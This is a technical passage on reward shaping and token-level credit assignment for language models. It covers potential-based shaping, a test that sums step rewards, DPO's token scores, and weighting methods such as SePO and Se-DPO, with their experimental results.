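If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a move forward gains a bonus of 3 and a move back loses it, so the two moves together still have a total reward of −2, as they did without the bonus.

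Their theorem states that such a change preserves the optimal policies, whatever the potential and whatever the environment. To prove it, subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for the optimal policy and rearrange:

$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a')-\Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the new reward, and its solution is $Q^*-\Phi$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, subtracting it does not change which action is best. The same algebra works for any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. The course notes *Reward Shaping* add that advantages do not change, and they trace a similar result to Porteus (1975).

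A potential therefore does not affect which outputs count as good. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values already include the potential. The ideal potential for speeding up learning is the optimal value function. With the shaped rewards, the optimal policy then has a value of zero in every state, and any mistake produces an immediate expected loss.

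Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that no other additive bonus is safe. Here, a safe bonus must preserve the optimal policies for every original reward function and every environment with the same states and actions, including environments in which any action might lead to any state. For one particular reward function, many other bonuses are harmless, such as an extra point for the output that is already the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) weakens the assumption about the environment. The designer may know that some transitions are impossible, as long as any two possible next states could be reached by different actions. Text meets this condition because every token leads to a different prefix. But the proof assumes a discount below 1, and the bonus must still be safe for every reward function.

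Bonuses that lack the guarantee can still be useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write step bonuses for agents in small grid worlds, and note that these bonuses are not potential-based. In a task that required a key to open a door, the agents' success rate was 2.3 per cent without bonuses and 97.6 per cent with bonuses the model had revised in response to diagnostics. In another task, the model's first set of bonuses lowered the success rate from 64 to 38 per cent, though results varied widely between runs.

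### Why the potential must be equal at all endings

Along a path of $N$ steps, the added terms cancel except for the first and last, which leaves $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy influences the final state $s_N$ but not the starting state $s_0$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows the consequence with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the first earns $1000\gamma$ with the added terms and the second earns $100+10\gamma$, so the worse ending wins whenever $\gamma$ exceeds $10/99$.

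Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a path ends. Without a discount, any other number also works if it is the same at every ending, because it adds the same constant to every total. With a discount, a shared nonzero potential counts for less after a longer path, so it could still change the ranking.

The condition on endings is easy to overlook in a task with one goal, but in text generation every finished answer is a separate ending. Only one path leads to each prefix, so any step reward is the change in some function of the prefix, such as the sum of the rewards so far. Jenner and colleagues describe a similar case, a number line on which every step leads further from zero. At most one path connects any two states on that line, so under any reward function, a path's total reward depends only on where it starts and ends. Without the condition on endings, every step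 reward for text would count as potential-based, and the theorem would be false.

### The sum test for text

Let $s_t$ be the prefix after $t$ tokens, so that $s_0$ is the prompt $c$, and let $g(s_{t-1},y_t)$ be a step reward that depends on the prefix and the next token. The plain outcome reward is zero for every token except the last, which earns $r(c,y)$. There is no discount. Then the step rewards satisfy

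$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(s_{t-1},y_t)=r(c,y)+k(c)\quad\text{for every finished output } y$$

if and only if $g$ is the plain outcome reward plus $\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$, for some potential $\Phi$ that is equal at all endings for the same prompt.

One direction is the cancellation above: the changes in potential add up to $\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(c)$, which is the same for every output. For the other direction, suppose the sums are right. Let $\Phi$ be the sum of the step rewards so far at every unfinished prefix, and $k(c)$ at every ending. Before the last token, the change in $\Phi$ is exactly $g$, and the plain outcome reward is zero, so the two sides agree. At the last token they agree as well, because

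$$r(c,y)+k(c)-\Phi(s_{T-1})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(s_{t-1},y_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}g(s_{t-1},y_t)=g(s_{T-1},y_T)$$

The proof treats the sum of rewards so far as a function of the prefix, which is guaranteed when each prefix has only one history. A noisy image can have several histories, but the proof still works if every complete path has the right total. Two paths to the same noisy image can continue in the same way, so their sums so far must be equal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a general version for discounted rewards: two reward functions differ by potential shaping if and only if their total rewards from a given starting state differ by a constant.

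A developer can therefore test step rewards by adding them up over each whole output and checking whether the totals equal the outcome rewards, apart from one constant per prompt. If they do, the order of the outputs, the gaps between their rewards, the Bradley–Terry predictions and the ranking of all policies by expected reward are unchanged. If the totals are only an increasing function of the outcome reward, the order of the outputs stays the same, but the ranking of policies by expected reward could change, as it did when a best score of 10 became 100.

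Changes in value pass the test. If every token earns the value of the new prefix minus the value of the old one, and the last token earns the outcome reward minus the value of the last prefix, the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(V(s_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big)+r(c,y)-V(s_{T-1})=r(c,y)-V(c)$$

The cancellation holds even if $V$ is inaccurate. A poor estimate may slow training, but it can't change which outputs are best, as long as the last step uses the true outcome reward.

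Rewarding each token with the value of the prefix it produces can change the ranking of outputs. The total is then the outcome reward plus the values of all the unfinished prefixes, and the sum of those values differs between outputs, sometimes only because one output is longer. If every unfinished prefix has a value of 0.8 and both outputs score 1, a ten-step solution receives 8.2 in total and a twenty-step solution receives 16.2. Giving each step the full outcome reward also makes the total depend on length. Ten steps towards a score of 0.9 receive 9 in total, while twenty steps towards a score of 0.5 receive 10. Fixed bonuses for milestones preserve the ranking only if every output receives the same total bonus. A model can exploit these errors in the ranking, but they exist before any training.

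### With a penalty for distance from the reference model

The test is the same when training penalises distance from a reference model. Adding $k(c)$ to the reward of every output multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and the normalising sum $Z(c)$ by $e^{k(c)/\beta}$, so the optimal distribution stays the same. If finished outputs have a potential of zero, a potential-based reward lowers the soft value of each prefix by its potential and doesn't change the optimal next-token probabilities.

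The converse is stronger here than in the unpenalised case. Suppose that two outcome rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same optimal model, with the same $\beta$ and the same reference model. Solving the formula for the optimal model for each reward, as DPO does, gives

$$r_1(c,y)-r_2(c,y)=\beta\log Z_1(c)-\beta\log Z_2(c)$$

for every output that the reference model can produce. The right-hand side depends only on the prompt. So under the penalty, step rewards whose totals fail the test always change the optimal model. An extra point for the best output is no longer harmless, because it makes that output more probable. Multiplying all rewards by 2 isn't harmless either, since it has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

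With the soft value as the potential, the step reward for a token becomes

$$V_\beta(s_t)-V_\beta(s_{t-1})=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}$$

where $V_\beta$ at a finished output is its outcome reward. These step rewards add up to $r(c,y)-V_\beta(c)$, so they pass the test.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar identity for models trained to imitate demonstrations. Here, training encourages randomness instead of closeness to a reference model, and the log-probability of a token under the imitating model is a step reward plus a change in soft value. The paper concludes that log-probabilities can serve as step rewards. This is correct for the reward that makes the imitating model optimal, but that reward may not be a good measure of quality. Li and colleagues point out that maximising the sum of log-probabilities favours short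 answers, because log-probabilities are never positive.

They compensate by subtracting the log-probabilities of a half-trained version of the same model. The subtraction changes the totals of different outputs by different amounts, so it is not potential-based. They instead give a bound. If the total new reward rises by $m$, the total old reward rises by at least $m-2H\delta$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the largest difference between the two rewards at any step. For 500 tokens and a difference of 0.01, the bound guarantees an increase in the old reward only if the new reward rises by more than 10.

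### Advantages and Q-values as rewards

Many developers estimate the quality of a reasoning step by having a model complete the solution several times from that step and recording how often it succeeds. They can use this success rate directly, as a Q-value, or subtract the value of the earlier prefix to get an advantage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this choice matters.

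They also show that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$, good or bad, can serve as an optimal process reward. For every policy $\pi$, the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages under $\pi$ equals the expected reward of $\pi$ minus the expected reward of $\mu$. The expected reward of $\mu$ is the same for every $\pi$, so the process reward and the original reward have the same best policy. For text with an outcome reward, advantages are changes in value, so this is the sum test again.

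The negative result rests on a two-step example, which we can read as having four possible answers. Each answer has opening F or G and ending 1 or 2. The answers F1, F2, G1 and G2 score 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ chooses opening F and picks ending 2 after either opening, so under $\mu$ F is worth 0 and G is worth 1/2. The two kinds of step reward then add up as follows.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Advantages, first step + second step | Q-values, first step + second step |
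|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| F2 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| G1 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| G2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

The advantages sum exactly to the outcome rewards because the prompt's value under $\mu$ is 0. Summing the Q-values ranks G1 first, so a model that maximised that sum would lose a third of a point. Jia and colleagues call using Q-functions in place of a reward model "theoretically incorrect".

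Summing Q-values can fail, as the example shows, but it doesn't always. With an optimal $\mu$ and outputs of equal length, the sum still ranks the best output first, because no prefix is worth more than the prompt and every prefix of the best output is worth as much as the prompt. The sum can fail when $\mu$ is poor or the outputs differ in length, both of which are common in practice. The problem arises only when Q-values are added across steps. At any single prefix, Q-values and advantages rank the next tokens identically, because they differ only by the value of that prefix, which is the same for every token.

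For the same reason, a learner that uses the advantage but looks only one step ahead can choose the wrong opening, even though the ranking of finished outputs is preserved. In the table, the first step towards G gets 1/2 and the first step towards F gets 0, although the best answer begins with F. The second step makes up for this, but a search procedure that discards F after the first step never reaches that second step.

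Errors in estimated advantages can also add up over the steps of an output. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the estimates on some set of state-action pairs, and let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often any policy could visit a pair and how often that pair occurs in the set. Jia and colleagues show that, with $H$ steps, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, plus any shortfall from the optimiser itself. With 10 steps, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that predicts advantages directly may produce values whose sum over an output is wrong. Taking differences of one estimated value function avoids this, since its errors cancel within each output.

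### Learning step rewards from totals

Estimating advantages requires fresh completions, or at least some information about intermediate states. Jia and colleagues also ask whether a fixed collection of finished attempts, each with only a total score, is enough. They split the data in half and use one half to choose, from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate step-reward functions, the one whose sums best fit the recorded totals by least squares. They then use this function to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and pass the completed data to any algorithm that takes step rewards.

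They assume that the true total really is a sum of step rewards and that the true function is among the candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the expected total reward of a new policy $\pi$ is then at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $d(s,a)$ is the probability of passing through state $s$ and taking action $a$ there. The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover the states and actions of the new policy. A cruder analysis would use the same ratio for whole paths, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose that the data come from 20 random choices between two actions, and the new policy always takes the first. Its one path is about a million times more probable under the new policy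 than in the data. But if the state records only the step number, each state and action it needs occurs in half of the attempts, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2.

Coverage of single steps is enough, even though a wrong step-reward function could fit the totals through errors that cancel, with rewards too high before some state and too low after it. If many outputs in the data pass through that state, they combine different beginnings with different continuations. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if every beginning has nearly the same error and every continuation has nearly the opposite error. A new combination of these beginnings and continuations therefore also has roughly the right total.

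The argument is much weaker for token-level text, because different beginnings never lead to the same prefix. After 20 binary choices, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is about a million too. Jia and colleagues concede that for text their coefficient essentially reduces to coverage of whole paths. Their comparison still holds in a weaker sense, since the standard guarantees for learning from true step rewards depend on the same coefficient and weaken as it grows. But the promised exponential improvement applies to problems such as robotics, where many histories can lead to the same position.

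A version for pairwise comparisons replaces least squares with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, and the paper extends it to DPO. The bound then gains a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where total rewards range from 0 to $V_{\max}$. This factor is about 110,000 when $V_{\max} = 5$. The paper attributes the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model itself, which makes large gaps in reward hard to measure.

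### Why totals do not identify the steps

These guarantees concern totals, and a function can predict every total correctly while its step rewards are arbitrary. The example with four answers has six step rewards, two for the openings and four for the endings, and the four totals leave two of them free. We can raise the reward for opening F by 100 and lower the rewards for both of its endings by 100 without changing anything observable. The same applies to G. Any text-generation problem has one free number for every unfinished prefix after the prompt, and choosing these numbers is the same as choosing a potential.

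*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far unlimited data of different kinds can determine a reward function. Exact totals for complete paths determine it up to a potential that is zero at the start. Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete paths also leave the overall level of those totals undetermined, and choices between lotteries over complete paths leave both the level and the scale undetermined. None of these data determine the rewards for steps that can never occur. The results assume unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons of finished outputs can't remove the ambiguity.

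Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments can identify the reward of every possible step if people judge a fragment by the sum of its rewards (its partial return), because each step can be compared with an empty fragment. This result depends on the noise in people's choices, since perfectly consistent choices would reveal only an order. It also depends on people judging fragments by partial return, which predicted choices less well than regret did in Knox and colleagues' delivery game.

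When the data don't determine how reward is split across steps, the split depends on other factors, such as the network's initial weights, a bias toward small values, or a method designed to redistribute credit. Splits with the same optimum can still lead to very different learning speeds. A developer who takes the learned step rewards as showing which steps were good is drawing a conclusion the data don't support.

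### When a preference over histories is a sum of step rewards

So far, the total has been either a known outcome reward or, in Jia and colleagues' work, a sum by assumption. One can also begin with a person's preferences over complete histories and ask when any step rewards could represent them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern for preferences between lotteries:

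- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only by being indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences contain no cycles. (The win chance can already fail here.)
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

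The axioms hold if and only if each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility from adding it to the history, $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. These rewards sum to the utility of the complete history, up to a constant.

Bowling and colleagues consider this solution trivial because the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before, which an agent with limited memory can't compute. This objection matters less for a language model, which reads the whole prefix. If people rank only finished texts, their preferences don't include utilities for unfinished ones. We can therefore choose any numbers for those utilities, and they again form a potential.

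A further axiom is necessary if the reward may depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any two histories $A$ and $B$ and any step $t$ placed in front of both,

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big),\qquad 0\le\gamma(t)\le1$$

An earlier step may shrink the difference in utility between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward $r(t)$ for each step $t$ such that $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$.

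Liking a joke only the first time violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a joke is worth 2 when new and 0 when repeated, while a useful remark is worth 1. On its own, the joke is worth 1 more than the remark. After the same joke, it is worth 1 less, since the joke told twice is worth 2 in total and the joke followed by the remark is worth 3. The equation would then require $\gamma(t)=-1$, which the axiom rules out. So no reward that depends only on the latest sentence can represent this taste, but a reward that depends on the whole prefix can, by assigning 2 to the joke only if it hasn't appeared before.

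*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) draws the related conclusion that adding up the utilities of separate monetary bets is inconsistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. For example, if a person's utility is the square root of total winnings, two prizes of 100 have a combined utility of about 14.1, not $10+10$, because the second prize adds less utility once the person has won the first.

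*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) considers a series of increasingly strict axioms. Its additivity axiom leads to ordinary step rewards that add up. The strictest axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the first and last states matter, so the utility of a path is the change in a potential between them. For text, this axiom adds no restriction, because the final text contains the path that led to it. For images, it requires that two denoising paths to the same picture be equally good, which is plausible if people see only the picture.

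## What DPO says about single tokens

DPO learns from comparisons of complete answers, but the trained model gives every token a probability. We can therefore compute a score for any token in any answer:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}$$

The score is positive if training made the token more likely after that prefix and negative if training made it less likely. Over a whole answer, the scores add up to the log-ratio reward in DPO's loss, so they can be read as step rewards that require no extra training. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al., 2024) gives this reading a theoretical basis.

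### Deriving DPO from step rewards

The original derivation of DPO treats an answer as a single choice. The token-level derivation starts from step rewards $g(s_{t-1},y_t)$ and assumes that people compare two answers by their total rewards, following Bradley–Terry. Let $V(s)$ be the soft value of the rewards still to come, which is zero once the answer is finished. With a penalty for distance from the reference model, the Bellman equation becomes

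$$Q(s_{t-1},y_t)=g(s_{t-1},y_t)+V(s_t),\qquad V(s_{t-1})=\beta\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s_{t-1})\,e^{Q(s_{t-1},y)/\beta}$$

The first equation needs no average over next states, because the prefix and the token determine the next prefix. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(y_t\mid s_{t-1})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})\,e^{(Q(s_{t-1},y_t)-V(s_{t-1}))/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}=Q(s_{t-1},y_t)-V(s_{t-1})$$

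The right-hand side is the soft advantage of the token, meaning its advantage measured with soft values. Now rearrange the Bellman equation to $g=Q-V(s_t)$ and add up over the answer:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(s_{t-1},y_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q(s_{t-1},y_t)-V(s_t)\big)=V(c)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(Q(s_{t-1},y_t)-V(s_{t-1})\big)$$

The last step moves every $V$ back by one place. The values of the intermediate prefixes occur on both sides and cancel, the value at the end is zero, and only the value of the prompt is left over. Replacing each soft advantage by its log-ratio gives

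$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g(s_{t-1},y_t)=V(c)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_{t-1})}$$

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two totals, so $V(c)$ cancels as well. The result is exactly the original DPO loss, so we train the model the same way, though the new derivation changes how we interpret it.

Each of its conditions matters:

- Transitions must be deterministic. If a user's reply or a search result can arrive in the middle of an answer, $Q$ contains the average value of the possible next states, while the sum contains the value of the one that occurred. The difference is luck, and it doesn't cancel.
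- Both answers must start from the same prompt, or their $V(c)$ terms differ.
- Both answers must be complete. After $k$ tokens, the scores add up to the rewards so far plus $V(s_k)-V(c)$, which includes what the prefix may still turn into.
- People must choose between totals as Bradley–Terry assumes.

The third condition shows how DPO would rank prefixes. When the only reward is for the finished output, a perfectly trained DPO model ranks them by soft value, so the ranking depends on $\beta$ and the reference model.

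Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log-ratios can represent any step rewards up to a potential, so DPO gives up no generality. They also show that the raw outputs of any language model, before conversion to probabilities, are optimal Q-values for some step reward. This second result holds even for an untrained network, so the step reward may not be one that anybody wants.

### One total, several splits

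The derivation supports two separate claims: the loss constrains the sum of the scores over an answer, and each score is a soft advantage at the exact optimum. Neither claim implies that the individual scores are right in a model trained on a finite dataset.

Suppose that answers have two tokens. The first is F or G, the second is 1 or 2, the reference model chooses each with probability 0.5, and $\beta=1$. The dataset contains one comparison, in which F1 beats G2. Three different models fit it equally well:

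| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of 1 after F | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Probability of 2 after G | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Scores of F and 1 in the winner | 0.47, 0 | 0, 0.47 | −0.22, 0.59 |
| Scores of G and 2 in the loser | −0.92, 0 | 0, −0.92 | 0.18, −1.20 |
| Predicted chance that F1 beats G2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted chance that F1 beats F2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
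| Predicted chance that F1 beats G1 | 80% | 50% | 41% |

Models X, Y and Z all have a gap of $\log 4\approx1.39$ between the two answers and a loss of about 0.22. Model X puts all the credit on the first token, and model Y puts all of it on the second. Model Z scores the winner's first token below the loser's.

The last two rows show which data would separate them. F1 and F2 share their first token, so its score cancels and the comparison depends only on the second token. If enough people judge F1 against each of the other three answers, the gaps determine the ratios between the four probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, these ratios determine every token score. Freely chosen step rewards would still have an undetermined potential, but DPO's scores don't, because the next-token probabilities must add up to 1 after each prefix.

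In real text, though, the alternatives to a single answer outnumber any dataset, and many prompts come with just one pair. The split then depends on how the network generalises from other prompts. Pairs that differ in only a few places would help, and *TD-DPO* (2026) constructs such pairs for dialogues used in autism therapy. The two answers have identical scores up to the first difference, and these cancel, so only the edited token and what follows can account for the label. Even such a pair doesn't measure a soft advantage directly, because comparing F1 with G1 shows what the first token is worth when the second is 1, while the soft advantage of F averages over everything that could follow.

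### Good answers with negative scores

Even at the exact optimum, a token of the winner can have a lower score than its counterpart in the loser. Prefixes A and B from the math example show this, if we treat each as a single token that the reference model picks half the time. With $\beta=5$, the prompt has a soft value of 4.9, A has 4.1 and B has 5.5. People prefer the best solution, which begins with A and scores 10, to the solution that begins with B and scores 6. Yet A has a soft advantage of −0.75 and B has one of +0.66. The winner makes up the difference in its later tokens, which carry out the clever substitution correctly and have a total soft advantage of 5.9. A is the worse opening for the reference model under that penalty, and label inheritance would have wrongly preferred it.

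A necessary but predictable step also gets almost no credit. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token that the reference model already produces 99 per cent of the time can score at most about $0.01\beta$, while an unlikely mistake can score far below zero.

Moreover, averages over the reference model's own tokens can't be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

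Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble its own output and their scores must fall on average. In a run with this prior fine-tuning, the total scores of the preferred and rejected answers both fell below zero while the gap between them grew. The typical preferred answer in such a run contains many tokens with negative scores, so the sign of a token's score doesn't show whether the token is good or bad.

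### The early evidence

To see whether the scores find errors in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. They took a correct summary and changed the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores picked out both false statements and changed little elsewhere. Two more edited summaries, one with a "busted knee" and one with an iPhone that didn't belong there, gave similar results.

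These three hand-made cases are fairly easy because each pair shares nearly all its tokens. The researchers called the evidence qualitative and asked for a large-scale study. Others have described it more confidently. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that the paper demonstrated token-level credit assignment, and *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites it as evidence that DPO can distribute reward to key tokens.

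The paper's other experiment used beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones. The derivation implies that, for an optimal DPO model, searching for probable text amounts to searching for high reward. On 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, using five beams raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. Rafailov and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

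The gain fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because beam search also avoids sampling improbable tokens, which might help any model. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same summaries behaved similarly, improving with two beams and getting worse with more.

### Changing the weight of each token

Plain DPO adds up the token scores with equal weight. Several methods weight tokens unequally, on the view that a few tokens determine most comparisons.

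Token-level DPO, or TDPO, which Yongcheng Zeng and co-authors introduced in 2024, changes the baseline of each score. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the loss keeps DPO's log-ratios and adds a term for the difference in "sequential forward KL" between the two answers. This quantity is the divergence of the new model from the reference model over the whole vocabulary, added up over the positions in the answer:

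$$D(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_{t-1})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_{t-1})\big)$$

In the basic version of TDPO, an answer's total becomes its summed log-ratios plus $\beta D(y)$. The formula for the reference model's average shows that this is the same as subtracting from each token's score the average score of the tokens the reference model might have written there. This removes the downward drift, but it doesn't determine which tokens people cared about.

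In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (SePO), Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) discard most tokens. They first train a small model with DPO and use it to score every token in the dataset. They keep the highest-scoring 30 per cent of tokens in each winner and the lowest-scoring 30 per cent in each loser. They then train a larger model to raise the average log-probability of the kept winner tokens relative to that of the kept loser tokens.

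On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model beat GPT-4's answers 15.5 per cent of the time after SePO and 13.5 per cent after DPO. But SePO also drops the reference model and averages over length. SimPO, which does both but trains on all tokens, reached 14.7 per cent, so selecting tokens probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. SePO did less well on maths and coding, where it came first in 40 per cent of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that skipping tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning.

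Their best evidence that the scores carry information comes from varying how much of the data the small model was trained on. When it was trained on less than 40 per cent, its selections left a 1.1-billion-parameter model worse than before training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the threshold was 70 per cent. The selections can evidently help or harm the larger model, depending on the quality of the token scores.

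Se-DPO keeps all the tokens but gives each a weight that changes during training. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, replace the plain sum of token scores $\hat r_t$ with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the weights $c_t$ average 1 within each answer. They show that if the scores are noisy estimates of true token rewards, the weights that minimise noise for a given amount of signal are proportional to the size of the true reward divided by the variance of the noise. Neither quantity is observable. They substitute the size of the current score for the first and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token for the second, and a very small network learns how to combine the two. The weighting begins after a short phase of plain DPO, about 4 per cent of the training.

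The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and labels from a reward model called ArmoRM. The frozen variant computes the weights once, at the end of the plain phase.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Frozen weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

The answers also became longer, but the lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 was still about 9 points after correcting for length. The drop on MT-Bench is a more serious concern. In a second run with labels from a different reward model, Se-DPO scored above 9 on writing and the humanities but only 3.9 on maths and 4.6 on coding. SePO was relatively weak in the same areas, so unequal weights may not suit tasks in which every step matters.

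Zhao and colleagues defend using DPO's own scores on the grounds that the ranking of tokens stabilizes during training. They attribute the odd scores that others have found to early training. But they measure stability partly by correlation with the final checkpoint, which has to reach 1 at the end, and a score can stabilize at the wrong value. Their weights also depend on the size of a score, regardless of whether it is correct, so a large error could receive more weight. A separate check is somewhat reassuring, since the tokens with the highest weights were not the ones whose scores fluctuated most.

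Unequal weights also have a theoretical drawback. The intermediate values cancel only in an unweighted sum, which is why Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation. A weighted loss fits a different total to people's choices and generally leads to a different optimal model. Higher win rates can justify using the weights in practice, but they don't establish that the weights reflect what made people prefer an answer. The same doubt applies to *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which adds a correction based on estimated token-level risk to the ordinary loss.

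### How well the totals generalise

All these methods rely on scores whose sum, at least, should be sound. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO's log-ratio reward with an ordinary reward model, using the same starting model, data and loss for both.

In a small controlled test, the researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both ordinary and log-ratio reward models to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary models remained perfect, but the log-ratio models were right about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. They failed because making "Yes" more likely takes probability away from other tokens, which can include "Certainly". An ordinary reward model works from an internal representation of the answer, in which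 "Yes" and "Certainly" are close together.

The gap was smaller with realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the log-ratio rewards ranked 65 per cent of new pairs correctly, against 75 per cent for the ordinary models. On paraphrased and translated answers, the log-ratio rewards scored 60 per cent and the ordinary models 67. But on maths and code, which were new subjects for both, the log-ratio rewards did better, with 72 per cent against 62. They seem to depend more on particular words, which hurts their accuracy more when the wording changes than when the subject does.

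Razin and colleagues scored whole answers, so their results bear on token scores only indirectly. But if the sum of the token scores ranks two answers wrongly, at least some of those scores must be wrong. A reward that depends heavily on wording is also probably unreliable for identifying which word mattered.

### Tests against known errors

Published examples of token scores give mixed evidence. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows a maths problem in which DPO gives high scores to line breaks but not to the decisive numbers. In an example from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the scores are nearly uniform, though several wrong tokens score lower. Both papers propose alternatives to plain DPO, so their examples may not be typical. The salary summary may not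 be typical either.

Chen and colleagues also used DPO's token scores as rewards in reinforcement learning on two sets of maths problems. With one algorithm, the model trained on token scores solved 48.0 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 46.7 per cent for the model trained on a single reward at the end. With another algorithm, the token scores gave the lower result, 47.6 per cent compared with 48.6 per cent. One would expect a clearer advantage if the scores assigned credit well.

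A more direct test uses ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step maths solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up DPO's token scores within each step and checks whether low totals identify the errors. Its alternative, a prefix-value model, learns from finished solutions how likely each prefix is to end in a correct answer. The paper also has each reward model choose the best of several complete solutions.

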